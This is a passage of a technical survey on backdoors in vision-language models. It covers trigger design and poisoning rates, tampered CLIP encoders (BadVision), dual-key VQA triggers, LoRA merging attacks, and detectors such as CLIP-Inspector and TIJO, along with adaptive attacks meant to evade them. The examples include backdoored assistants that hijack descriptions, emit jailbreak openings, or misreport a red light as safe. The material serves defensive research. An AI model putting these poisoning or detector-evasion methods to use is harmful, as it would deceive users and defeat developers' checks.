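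A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, usually a border, that the user adds to every picture before it enters the frozen encoder. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, trained a border 30 pixels wide on data in which 5% of the pictures had a small corner patch and a false label. With CLIP on CIFAR-10, the patch produced the false label 99.99% of the time, and clean accuracy did not change. Since the border is the same for every picture and the text embeddings stay fixed, the patch must act entirely through the image encoder. With a ResNet-50, the patch had to be close to the border, and success fell to 18% when they were 54 pixels apart. With CLIP, placing the patch in the centre did not cause this drop.

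In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tampered with the underlying model's weights instead of the prompt, so that a backdoor appears once the victim trains a clean visual prompt on that model. The attack worked 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, but they left CLIP to future work.

An adapter is a small network that corrects the encoder's output. In *AdaptPrompt* (2025), a deepfake detector, the adapter and learned prompt together have about 602,000 trained parameters, roughly 0.1% of the size of the model they adapt. Bai's generator is also a small network that takes the output of a frozen image encoder as input, so the same kind of training would probably work on an adapter, but direct tests on CLIP are hard to find.

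A low-rank update, or LoRA, changes the encoder's effective weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A* to a large weight matrix *W*:

$$W'=W+BA$$

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and a rank of 8, the update contains about 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, tested what happens when a user merges six fine-tuned copies of CLIP, one of them malicious. An earlier attack worked 98.6% of the time when the attacker fine-tuned all the weights, but only 57.3% with LoRA at rank 8, apparently because the weights moved much less. LoBAM restores the effect by training a malicious copy and a benign one and exaggerating the difference:

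$$\theta_{\mathrm{upload}}=\theta_{\mathrm{benign}}+\lambda(\theta_{\mathrm{malicious}}-\theta_{\mathrm{benign}})$$

With λ between 4 and 10, success rose to 99.4%. A merging method that learns how much weight to give each copy reduced it to 74.5%. The paper's main results omit the merged model's clean accuracy, so they don't show whether a user would notice the attack. *BADTV* (2025) studies a related risk in task vectors, which are weight differences that a user adds to CLIP to teach it a task or subtracts to make it forget one.

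### Finding and removing a prompt backdoor

Defences designed for other backdoors did badly against Bai's attack. On one dataset, Bai and colleagues found that CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 87.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 99.0%. Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small patch that sends every picture to one class, did not detect the backdoor, as expected, because the trigger is spread over the whole picture.

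CLIP-Inspector, from April 2026, is a detector made for learned prompts, and its tests are the most thorough in this area. The auditor needs the delivered model, a list of possible target classes, and 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. For each class *c*, the program searches for a faint pattern that makes *c* beat its strongest rival:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathrm{mean}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq c}s_i(x+\delta)\Big]$$

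No colour value may change by more than 4 out of 255. The search takes 32 steps per class. In a backdoored model, the search quickly finds a pattern that works for the attacker's target class, but it makes little progress for other classes. The program flags the model if one class stands out in this way.

Jindal and colleagues trained 50 CoCoOp models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. For the backdoors, they used Bai's attack and three older image attacks that they adapted to prompt learning. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored ones and flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its AUC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than guessing. All three errors were on datasets where CLIP has trouble telling new classes apart. The test was somewhat favourable because the list of 50 candidate classes always included the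 true target.

An attacker who knows how CLIP-Inspector works can train the prompt to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close copies. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 64.1% on trained classes and from 96.7% to 48.0% on new ones. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models. They discard one result because the reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time, and applying the same rule to every dataset would reduce the count to seven.

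The defender can also use the reconstructed pattern to repair the model, by adding it to correctly labelled pictures and briefly retraining the prompt network on them. The next table compares this with fine-tuning on other data. The average covers all four attacks and the adaptive version.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Success, Bai's attack | Success, average |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.0% | 84.4% |
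| Clean pictures | 85.2% | 64.6% |
| With random noise | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| With a pattern found for the wrong class | 60.3% | 47.0% |
| With the reconstructed trigger | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about 1 point on average. As with InverTune, most of the benefit comes from identifying the right target and training against an approximate trigger. Bai's attack and this defence have been tested only on versions of CLIP, not on newer encoders such as SigLIP 2.

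Huang and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished clean visual prompts from backdoored ones perfectly, but it needed around 60 example prompts, which few users would have. For CLIP users, it is easier to remove the visual prompt altogether, since CLIP stayed accurate without it in the researchers' tests.

### Who could carry out the attack

Bai's attack requires the attacker to train the generator and the trigger together and then deliver the result, so someone who only posts pictures on the web can't carry it out. The attacker must therefore be someone who adapts CLIP for a customer or publishes an adapted file for others to download. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA files for language models, and that users often merge them without examining the weights. It gives no comparable count for CLIP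 prompts.

Several organisations can also train a prompt together by exchanging updates to it instead of their pictures. *BadPromptFL* (2025) examines an attack by a participant, and *SABRE-FL* (2025) proposes a way to reject poisoned updates.

Someone who supplied some of the labelled training pictures might manage a cruder attack. One older attack that Jindal and colleagues adapted blends a fixed noise pattern into 10% of the training pictures, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time. But the noise is visible, and a customer could check every picture because there are only 16 per class.

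Because training a prompt takes so little data, the victim is also better off than with a tampered encoder. A customer with 16 labelled pictures per class can train a prompt without a supplier, using the official encoders. Going back to hand-written prompts removes the backdoor too. By the averages above, that would lower accuracy by about 10 points on the trained classes and raise it by about 4 on new ones.

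## Triggers split between picture and question

The attacks described so far each need only one trigger. A model that takes both a picture and a question can also have a backdoor that activates only when both contain a trigger. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design and compared it to one door with several keys.

The models answer questions about pictures, such as "What is on the table?", and have two parts. An object detector, trained beforehand, picks out 36 regions of the picture and describes each with a list of numbers. A second network combines these descriptions with the question and chooses an answer. Only the second network learns from the question-answering data, so developers can run the fixed detector once on every picture and store the results.

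The attacker trains the answering network and supplies it to the victim. The detector comes from a trusted source, and the attacker can't change it. In the main experiments, one part of the trigger is a square patch in the centre of the picture, a tenth as wide as the picture's shorter side. The other part is the word "consider" at the start of the question. When both are present, the attacker wants the model to answer "wallet", whatever the picture shows.

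### Why the training data need examples with one key

Take an invented example in which the picture shows a cup on a table, and the correct answer is "cup". The network could learn any of three rules:

| Patch in picture | Word in question | Answer if the word is enough | Answer if the patch is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Cup | Cup | Cup |
| Yes | No | Cup | Wallet | Cup |
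| No | Yes | Wallet | Cup | Cup |
| Yes | Yes | Wallet | Wallet | Wallet |

If the attacker adds only examples with both keys, the training data cover only the first and last rows, where all three rules agree. The network can then learn whichever rule is easiest. This is usually the rule based on the word, because the word always enters the network as the same token, while the patch must first pass through the detector. Examples with the word alone and the answer "cup" eliminate the first rule, and examples with the patch alone eliminate the second.

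Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. One part had both keys and the false answer, and the other two had one key each and the correct answer. At a total poisoning rate of 1%, only about one training example in 300 carried a false answer. Without the one-key examples, the word alone activated the backdoor 98% of the time, even with their best patch. Including them reduced this to 1.1%.

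### A detector between the patch and the network

The detector passes on only its highest-scoring regions, and it wasn't trained to detect magenta squares. It sometimes labels such a square as a lit screen, but often it outputs no new region there. The answering network then receives nearly the same input for the last two rows of the table, so it can't learn to answer "wallet" for one and "cup" for the other.

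A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the detector registers the patch in a share *p* of pictures, and the backdoor always works on those. On the rest, it works only as often as it does with the word alone, a rate *q*. The attack success rate is then

$$p+(1-p)q$$

The magenta square had a success rate of 78.5% and a *q* of 22.7%, so *p* is about 72%. The same calculation gives 98% for the best optimised patch.

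To optimise a patch, the attacker picks an object and an attribute, such as "flowers" and "purple", and adjusts the patch's pixels until the detector outputs that combination. The adjustment minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{CE}(o_i,t_{\mathrm{object}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(a_i,t_{\mathrm{attribute}})\Big]$$

Here *o_i* and *a_i* are the detector's predictions for region *i*, and the two *t* terms are the chosen labels. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the detector gives the chosen label a high probability. The weight λ is 0.1. The detector's own weights never change.

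Walmer and colleagues chose combinations that the detector rarely output, between 100 and 2,000 times across the training pictures, compared with more than 53,000 times for "blue sky". Optimising one patch on a single GPU took less than an hour for the smallest detector and five to six hours for the largest.

The experiments compared optimised patches with plain squares and with cut-outs from photographs of the same objects. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, with eight models per patch.

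| Patch | Both keys | Word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colour, average of five | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Photograph cut-out, average of five | 68.7% | 38.8% |
| Optimised, average of five | 91.6% | 7.4% |
| Magenta square | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Optimised for purple flowers | 98.3% | 1.1% |

The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, and clean accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of an unpoisoned model's 60.75%. The cut-outs did worse than plain squares, so a picture of real purple flowers cannot replace a patch fitted to the detector.

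Poisoning more of the data didn't make up for a poor patch either. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the magenta square succeeded only 87.1% of the time, and the word alone worked 14.1% of the time. The purple-flowers patch did better at a rate of 0.1%, where it succeeded 91.1% of the time and the word alone worked 1.3% of the time.

### Ten networks and four detectors

Walmer and colleagues then trained 240 backdoored models, covering four detectors and ten answering networks with 23 million to 210 million parameters. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the trigger words and target answers. Each figure in the table is an average over the ten networks.

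| Detector | Plain patch, both keys | Plain patch, word alone | Optimised patch, both keys | Optimised patch, word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 21.8% | 88.2% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.3% | 20.2% | 94.9% | 3.6% |
| ResNeXt-152 | 80.6% | 17.7% | 94.5% | 3.6% |
| ResNeXt-152, modified | 74.1% | 26.0% | 89.9% | 6.2% |

Average clean accuracy ranged from 61% to 68% depending on the network and detector, and no backdoored group was more than 0.2 points below its clean counterpart. The image key alone activated the backdoor less than 1% of the time in every combination.

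With optimised patches, average success was between 91% and 93% for all ten answering networks. Larger networks were better at responding only when both keys were present. The word alone worked 7% to 8% of the time in the four simplest networks and 4% to 5% in the four most accurate ones. The researchers' conclusion that more complex models are more vulnerable is therefore true of the answering networks only in a limited sense.

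The team also selected the optimised patches in this test, keeping the best three of ten for each detector. For the modified ResNeXt-152, attack success with the smallest network ranged from 70.5% to 93.4% across the ten. An attacker therefore can't rely on the first patch, but can easily test several because they train the model anyway.

### TrojVQA and the search for both keys

The team released these models as part of TrojVQA, a collection for testing detectors. It has 840 models: 240 clean, 240 with two-key backdoors, and 360 with ordinary backdoors that need only a word or only a patch. (Later papers on CLIP use the same name for an attack adapted from this work.)

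Their own detector, which examined the weights of each network's final layer, did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60 or less for two-key models and 0.61 for models with only a word trigger. Results for single architectures ranged from chance to perfect, but each of those tests had only 12 backdoored models.

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to reconstruct the triggers. For each possible answer, it searches for a word and a visual pattern that make the model give that answer when both are added to clean examples. Searching for the patch directly fails because a random starting patch may not affect the detector's output, which leaves the search with no gradient to follow. TIJO therefore bypasses the detector and searches for a list of numbers to add to the region descriptions. A small classifier then uses the lowest loss reached for any answer to predict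 whether the model has a backdoor.

The table gives the AUC for several methods. The middle column covers models with one key of the kind the method searches for. It gives a range where there are two or more groups of these models.

| Method | Searches for | One-key models | Two-key models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Text | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Neural Cleanse | Image | 0.59–0.71 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | Image | 0.98–0.99 | 0.48 |
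| TIJO, text only | Text | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, image only | Image | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, both | Text and image | 0.95–0.99 | 0.92 |

TABOR and the one-sided versions of TIJO find one-key backdoors almost perfectly, so their poor results on two-key models are not due to a weak search. TIJO's joint search works much better on two-key models, although its AUC is lower for optimised patches (0.86) than for plain ones (0.97). Adding the pattern to only the top region, instead of all 36, lowers the overall AUC from 0.92 to 0.72.

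Sur and colleagues found that some clean models also gave a loss close to zero, which they call "natural trojans". Their classifier learned to separate clean models from backdoored ones using labelled models from the same collection, which a customer with one suspect model would not have. They left the study of attackers who know about the method to future work.

### What the second key costs the attacker

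Requiring two keys helps hide a backdoor from searches that check only the picture or only the question. Walmer and colleagues put more weight on another advantage, that users are less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. If one ordinary picture in a thousand resembled the patch, and one ordinary question in a thousand independently contained the word, both would occur together once in a million. But this holds only if the model needs both keys. With plain patches, the word alone triggered the backdoor about a fifth of the time, so a user who happened to begin a few questions with "consider" could notice the strange answers.

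The attacker also has to control both inputs when using the backdoor. Walmer and colleagues imagine a fraudster exploiting software agents that buy and sell used cars. A dishonest seller can easily put a patch in a photograph, but the buyer's agent writes the question. The seller would have to influence its wording or know in advance a word that the agent always uses. In the second case, the patch alone would be enough to trigger the backdoor.

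On a public service where people upload a picture and type a question, the attacker controls both inputs but mostly affects only the answers they receive. That control is useful for getting the model to ignore its safety rules, but much less useful for deceiving other users.

### Two-key triggers in assistants and robots

Multimodal assistants such as LLaVA use an image encoder instead of the object detector, but they have the same problem. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in assistants, tests a version of Walmer's attack on the open models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The attack pairs the word "Consider" with a patch optimised on CLIP, and the two together are meant to make the model answer as if the picture were the Mona Lisa. The image encoder stayed frozen, and about 1% of the training examples contained both keys and the false response.

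| Model | One-key examples in training | Both keys | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 98.4% | 97.0% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 55.5% | 43.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 98.3% | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 95.7% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Adding one-key examples produced a backdoor that needed both keys in Qwen2.5-VL, but mostly weakened the attack in LLaVA-1.5. The choice of patch matters here too. When the target behaviour was a refusal to answer, a different optimised pair of triggers worked on LLaVA-1.5 98.8% of the time, while its text half alone worked 9.3% of the time. With a patch of plain noise, the pair worked 81.7% of the time and the text alone 79.1%, so the image key contributed almost nothing.

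Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found the same imbalance in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They measured each trigger's contribution with a Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a trigger with and without the other one present:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{image}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\mathrm{image})-v(\mathrm{none})\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\mathrm{both})-v(\mathrm{text})\big]$$

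The score *v* is the output's similarity to the attacker's chosen picture minus its similarity to the correct one. Across 18 settings, the text trigger contributed 0.74 to 1.00, and the image trigger contributed at most 0.14.

In half of these settings, every poisoned example had both triggers, so the model could learn the text trigger and ignore the image trigger. In the other half, each poisoned example had only one of the two, which should have taught the model to respond to either. The image trigger still contributed very little, so it was also hard to learn, as the plain patch had been in 2021.

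Researchers have also applied split triggers to models that control robots. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a physical object in the camera's view with a phrase in the instruction. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) combined a faint image pattern with a particular starting position of the robot's arm. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations and included frames that paired one trigger, or part of one, with the correct movement. On a cube-sorting task, the full combination worked 79% of the time and partial triggers never did. On a pick-and-place task, the full combination worked 43% of the time and partial triggers 46%, so the model had not learned to require both.

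A three-part version, which also needed a tag at the end of the instruction, was more consistent. It worked 71% and 63% of the time on the two tasks, and a different tag switched the backdoor off completely, even with the other triggers still present. Splitting the trigger makes it harder to find but doesn't hide what the robot does once the backdoor is active, and a check for unusual shifts in the arm's movements flagged this version on both tasks.

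## BadVision: an assistant inherits its encoder's backdoor

The attackers in the last section trained the network that answers the questions. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tampered only with the image encoder. Their attack, BadVision, extends the idea behind BadEncoder, which targeted classifiers, to assistants that answer in text.

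### How the encoder's faults reach the assistant

LLaVA-1.5 uses a downloaded copy of CLIP's image encoder. MiniGPT-4, another early open assistant, uses a public encoder called EVA, which Liu and Zhang class with the masked autoencoders. Both teams kept the encoder frozen to avoid degrading it, but freezing also preserves any backdoor it contains.

The picture *x* affects the answer *a* only through the encoder *f*. A small projector *P* converts the encoder's output for the language model *g*, which also receives the question *q*:

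$$p(a\mid x,q)=g\big(a\mid P(f(x)),\,q\big)$$

If a tampered encoder gave a street scene containing a trigger exactly the same features as a photograph of a cat, the language model would receive the same input for both images. For any question, it would then assign the same probabilities to the possible answers for both. It could detect a problem only if the cat didn't fit the conversation.

A larger language model probably wouldn't help much. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained only a 50-million-parameter projector to connect a frozen encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. A linear classifier on the projector's output distinguished objects from their backgrounds with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. They did not test backdoors, but in their system the encoder and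 projector had largely identified what was in the picture before the language model received their output.

### Why an assistant is harder to steer than a classifier

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to move one embedding into the region for the target class. In CLIP, that embedding can be as short as 512 numbers. An assistant reads a separate embedding for each part of the picture, and LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 of them, according to *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Liu and Zhang note that the features an assistant reads can exceed 40,000 numbers.

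The target is also more specific than DRUPE's. The features of DRUPE's triggered pictures could fall anywhere in the region for "truck", but Liu and Zhang want the assistant to describe one particular picture, including its colours, setting and background. Any difference from that picture's features can change the description.

### Two stages

The attacker chooses a target picture *r* and collects some ordinary photographs, 5,000 in the experiments. These don't need to come from the encoder's original training data. In the first stage, the attacker keeps the clean encoder *f* fixed and searches for one faint noise pattern δ that moves all the photographs towards the target:

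$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(r)\big)$$

The pattern covers the whole picture and may not change any colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

In the second stage, the attacker keeps this pattern fixed and fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, *f′*, to complete the move. The effectiveness loss is

$$L_e=-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x+\delta),f(r)\big)$$

A second term, which BadEncoder also uses, keeps the features of clean pictures close to their original values. A third term, meant to evade detectors, trains the encoder to ignore other noise patterns. BadVision doesn't need BadEncoder's term for the reference picture, because *f(r)* comes from the clean encoder and never changes.

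The first stage reduces how far the weights have to move. Without it, the final similarity between triggered pictures and the target was 0.66 for CLIP, compared with 0.85 for the full attack. Training took eight hours, used 27 gigabytes of GPU memory, and did not involve a language model.

### How often the assistant described the target

Liu and Zhang asked each assistant to caption triggered pictures, and counted the attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The table gives averages over five sets of pictures. "Noise only" is a faint pattern optimised against a clean encoder.

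| Assistant and encoder | Attack | Similarity, triggered pictures to target | Similarity, clean pictures to their original features | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | Noise only | 0.56 | – | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4, EVA | Noise only | 0.54 | – | 2% |
| MiniGPT-4, EVA | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.87 | 99% |
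| MiniGPT-4, EVA | BadVision | 0.76 | 0.87 | 99% |

On MiniGPT-4, the older BadEncoder attack worked as well as BadVision, so an assistant can inherit a backdoor without BadVision's refinements. On LLaVA-1.5, BadEncoder damaged the encoder so badly that even without the trigger, the assistant's score for captioning COCO photographs fell from 91.2 to 3.5. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's CLIP encoder, which is smaller than MiniGPT-4's EVA encoder, lacked the capacity to both learn the backdoor and keep its normal behaviour. Jia and colleagues had backdoored a version of CLIP with almost no loss of accuracy, but they tested only classification.

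The noise-only result is harder to interpret. On the VizWiz photographs, the pattern made LLaVA-1.5 with a clean encoder describe the target 53% of the time. Yet in another table, the same kind of attack lowers the VizWiz caption score only from 83.2 to 81.0. If half the captions had described the wrong picture, the score should have fallen much further. The two tests may have used different targets. Either way, BadVision's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is far above the noise-only rate, so most of its success comes from tampering with the encoder.

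### Eight benchmarks, with and without the trigger

Liu and Zhang then measured how much the trigger damages the assistants' general understanding of pictures. They used three captioning benchmarks, two sets of questions about pictures, and three versions of POPE, which asks whether a given object is present. The next table shows one benchmark of each kind. For captioning, CIDEr measures how closely the assistant's captions match captions that people wrote. The question sets are scored by accuracy, and POPE by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of present objects that the assistant found.

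| Assistant | Benchmark | Original encoder | BadVision, clean pictures | BadVision, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | POPE, adversarial | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO captions | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | VQAv2 questions | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | POPE, adversarial | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |

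On clean pictures, LLaVA-1.5 lost 4 to 5 points on each captioning benchmark and less than 1 point on the others. A user would be unlikely to notice the drop in conversation, but someone who reran the captioning benchmarks might.

The paper's headline average relative error for LLaVA-1.5 on triggered pictures is 77.6%, but the scores it lists for the eight benchmarks give about 86%. Neither average means much, because the same false picture affects scores so differently across benchmarks. An assistant that answers "no" to every POPE question gets an F1 of 0, even though it is right whenever the object is absent. That would explain why LLaVA-1.5 scored close to 0 on all three versions. On the question benchmarks, it kept about 35% accuracy, mostly by chance. Over a third of those questions were yes-or-no, and it got 54% of them right, compared with 15% of the open-ended ones.

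With the tampered encoder, the trigger made nearly all of MiniGPT-4's captions describe the wrong picture but lowered its VQAv2 score by only 3.4 points. The drop was small because the model was already poor at answering questions.

An untargeted version of BadVision disrupts the assistant's answers without controlling what it describes. It trains the encoder to make a triggered picture's features as different as possible from those of the clean picture, and also different from those of other triggered pictures. Training took two hours and caused a 98.7% relative error in LLaVA-1.5 across five benchmarks, while caption scores on clean pictures rose slightly. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 0.5%, far below what guessing would achieve on the yes-or-no questions, because the assistant had largely stopped giving sensible answers. Some replies were "The word." or a long run of repeated letters, so this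 version would be much easier to notice than the targeted one.

### A false picture instead of a fixed sentence

Many earlier backdoors in assistants insert words the attacker chose in advance. VLOOD, for example, adds "bad model with backdoor injection" to the answer whatever the topic. BadVision doesn't train the assistant to produce particular words. The language model processes the features of the wrong picture normally, so its answers are fluent and stay consistent across follow-up questions.

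In one example with the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, a photograph shows vehicles waiting at a red light. With the original encoder, the assistant tells the user to slow down. With the backdoor active, it describes a clear, tree-lined road, advises continuing, and then says turning left is also safe. This is a single example with a chat assistant, and Liu and Zhang did not test a driving system.

The attacker chooses a scene but has much less control over the assistant's wording. BadVision is therefore well suited to making an assistant misreport what is in a picture, but not to making it recommend a particular web address.

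### Transfer between assistants

The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 use the same CLIP encoder. BadVision succeeded 100% of the time on both without any further backdoor training. ImgTrojan, which poisons the assistant's training data, had to be run separately on each version and succeeded 86% and 66% of the time.

This is the only direct test of transfer, and it used two assistants with a shared design from the same developers. Liu and Zhang did not test unrelated assistants built on one tampered encoder. They also appear to have put the encoder into finished assistants, but a victim who downloaded it would train a new projector on its output. The backdoor should survive that training, because a projector that learns to handle ordinary pictures of cats correctly would handle a triggered picture in the same way.

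The trigger may be more fragile than the backdoor. Liu and Zhang point out that websites often alter shared images, which can destroy a faint trigger, and they leave this problem unsolved.

### What poisoned data do to detailed features

BadVision requires control of the encoder's weights. Liu and Zhang also tested whether an attacker could get a similar result by poisoning CLIP's training data, using Carlini and Terzis's attack and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. They measured the average similarity between a target picture and 4,000 triggered pictures from two datasets. The table shows the results for COCO, and the other dataset's were nearly identical.

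| Encoder | Clean | Carlini and Terzis's attack | BadCLIP (Liang et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.244 |

The largest increase in similarity was about 0.03, whereas BadVision raised it by 0.56, though on a larger CLIP encoder. Liu and Zhang give two reasons for the difference. A poisoned pair ties the trigger to a caption, and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. The attacker also can't predict exactly which features the encoder will learn for triggered pictures, while BadVision's loss specifies them.

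These measurements count against the idea that an attacker who poisons the web could decide in detail what an assistant describes. That is the strongest version of a broader claim, that poisoning the web would give an attacker control of assistants. The broader claim combines two results: a few hundred poisoned web pictures can backdoor CLIP, and assistants inherit CLIP's backdoors.

They don't rule out a weaker version, in which a poisoned encoder gives triggered pictures features that an assistant reads as "banana" even though they don't resemble those of the one banana photograph used for comparison. Liu and Zhang did not build an assistant on the poisoned encoders to test this, and they don't report whether the two backdoors worked in ordinary classification. Xiang and colleagues found that both attacks steered classifiers built on CLIP's frozen features nearly 100% of the time, so poisoning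 can change those features a great deal. But they did not test an assistant that generates text, so it is still unknown whether a data-poisoned CLIP would make LLaVA name the wrong object.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran BadVision on LLaVA-1.5 while testing a filter for incoming pictures. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and the caption score on clean pictures was 85.3, both close to the original results.

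Assistants can also inherit backdoors from components other than the encoder. In *Under the Skin* (2026), the encoder is clean, but the language model already has a backdoor that a trigger word activates. The language model handles embeddings from pictures and words in the same way, so an attacker can work backwards through the encoder to find a picture that produces the trigger word's embedding. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid the backdoor in the code that comes with a shared model. When a chosen word appears in the text, the code adds a fixed vector to the model's internal features. This attack needs no poisoned data or retraining, and they tested it on models including LLaVA and the newer Qwen3-VL.

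### Do current assistants still freeze their encoders?

Some developers do keep the vision encoder frozen. Google DeepMind did so in every Gemma 4 model except the 12-billion-parameter one, which has no encoder, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). But these encoders appear to be Google's own, so an outsider would have to tamper with them inside the company or persuade people to download an altered copy of the finished model. Lee and colleagues' system is closer to the case Liu and Zhang had in mind, because it reuses a frozen encoder from another developer's model, Kimi K2.6.

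Lee and colleagues say that most current models instead update the encoder and the language model together. The developers of Qwen3-VL, for example, started from the published weights of SigLIP 2. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), they first trained only the connection between the encoder and the language model, then trained the whole system on about 2 trillion tokens of text and images. Brown and colleagues say that Kimi K3's developers trained their encoder from scratch.

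There is little evidence on whether a backdoor would survive joint training. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the tampered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean pictures for three epochs, and the attack still worked 94% of the time. This was far less training than Qwen3-VL's, and it did not include a language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder, so an attacker would probably have to match the target picture at all three. There appears to be no published test of a BadVision encoder after joint training on this scale.

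## Assistants backdoored through instruction tuning

An attacker can also leave the image encoder clean and corrupt the examples that teach an assistant how to respond. Each example has a picture, a question or instruction, and a good answer. In a poisoned example, the attacker puts a trigger in the picture or the question and chooses the answer. The developer then trains as usual, and the assistant learns to give that kind of answer whenever the trigger appears.

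Early studies of this attack used different models, triggers and goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM*, the November 2025 benchmark that also re-tested split triggers, ran twelve attacks under the same conditions.

### Five kinds of harm

The benchmark sorts the attacker's goals into five groups and tests one example of each.

| Harm | What the assistant does when triggered | Counted as a success if the answer |
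|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Asked the colour of a bird's belly, it apologises and declines to answer | is exactly the attacker's refusal sentence |
| Malicious insertion | It describes the picture correctly, then adds "Bad model with backdoor injection." | ends with that sentence |
| Jailbreak | It starts to comply with a request that it should refuse | begins "Sure, here is" |
| Concept substitution | Asked what has stopped at a junction, it says a banana instead of a car | says "banana" in place of "car" |
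| Perceptual hijack | Asked about a dog, it describes the Mona Lisa | mentions the Mona Lisa |

The inserted sentence stands in for any text an attacker might want to append, such as an advertisement. Refusal and insertion require only a fixed string. Substitution is harder because the assistant has to answer the question normally but get one thing wrong. For jailbreaks, the test covers only the opening words, so it doesn't show how harmful the rest of the answer would be.

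### Text triggers and image triggers

The experiments used the two models already tested with split triggers, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters and a frozen encoder. The 20,000 clean training examples came from three datasets: COCO captions, VQAv2 questions and the dialogues written for LLaVA. Adding 200 poisoned examples gave a poisoning rate of about 1%.

Three of the twelve attacks put the trigger in the text, as one rare word, several rare words, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Four combine a text trigger with an image trigger. The other five work through the image alone, and one of them, Shadowcast, has no trigger. The table compares the single rare word with two image triggers, a small square of noise and a faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

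| Harm | Word, LLaVA | Word, Qwen | Square, LLaVA | Square, Qwen | Overlay, LLaVA | Overlay, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Insertion | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7% | 100% | 32.3% | 37.2% | 95.4% | 69.0% |
| Substitution | 73.0% | 77.5% | 17.1% | 19.9% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Hijack | 98.4% | 99.0% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 72.2% |

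The word trigger worked almost every time except in substitution, while the square trigger hardly worked. Even the square's 32.3% jailbreak rate on LLaVA shows little effect, because the same model complied 26.1% of the time without the trigger. The overlay did much better than the square, probably because it covers the whole picture.

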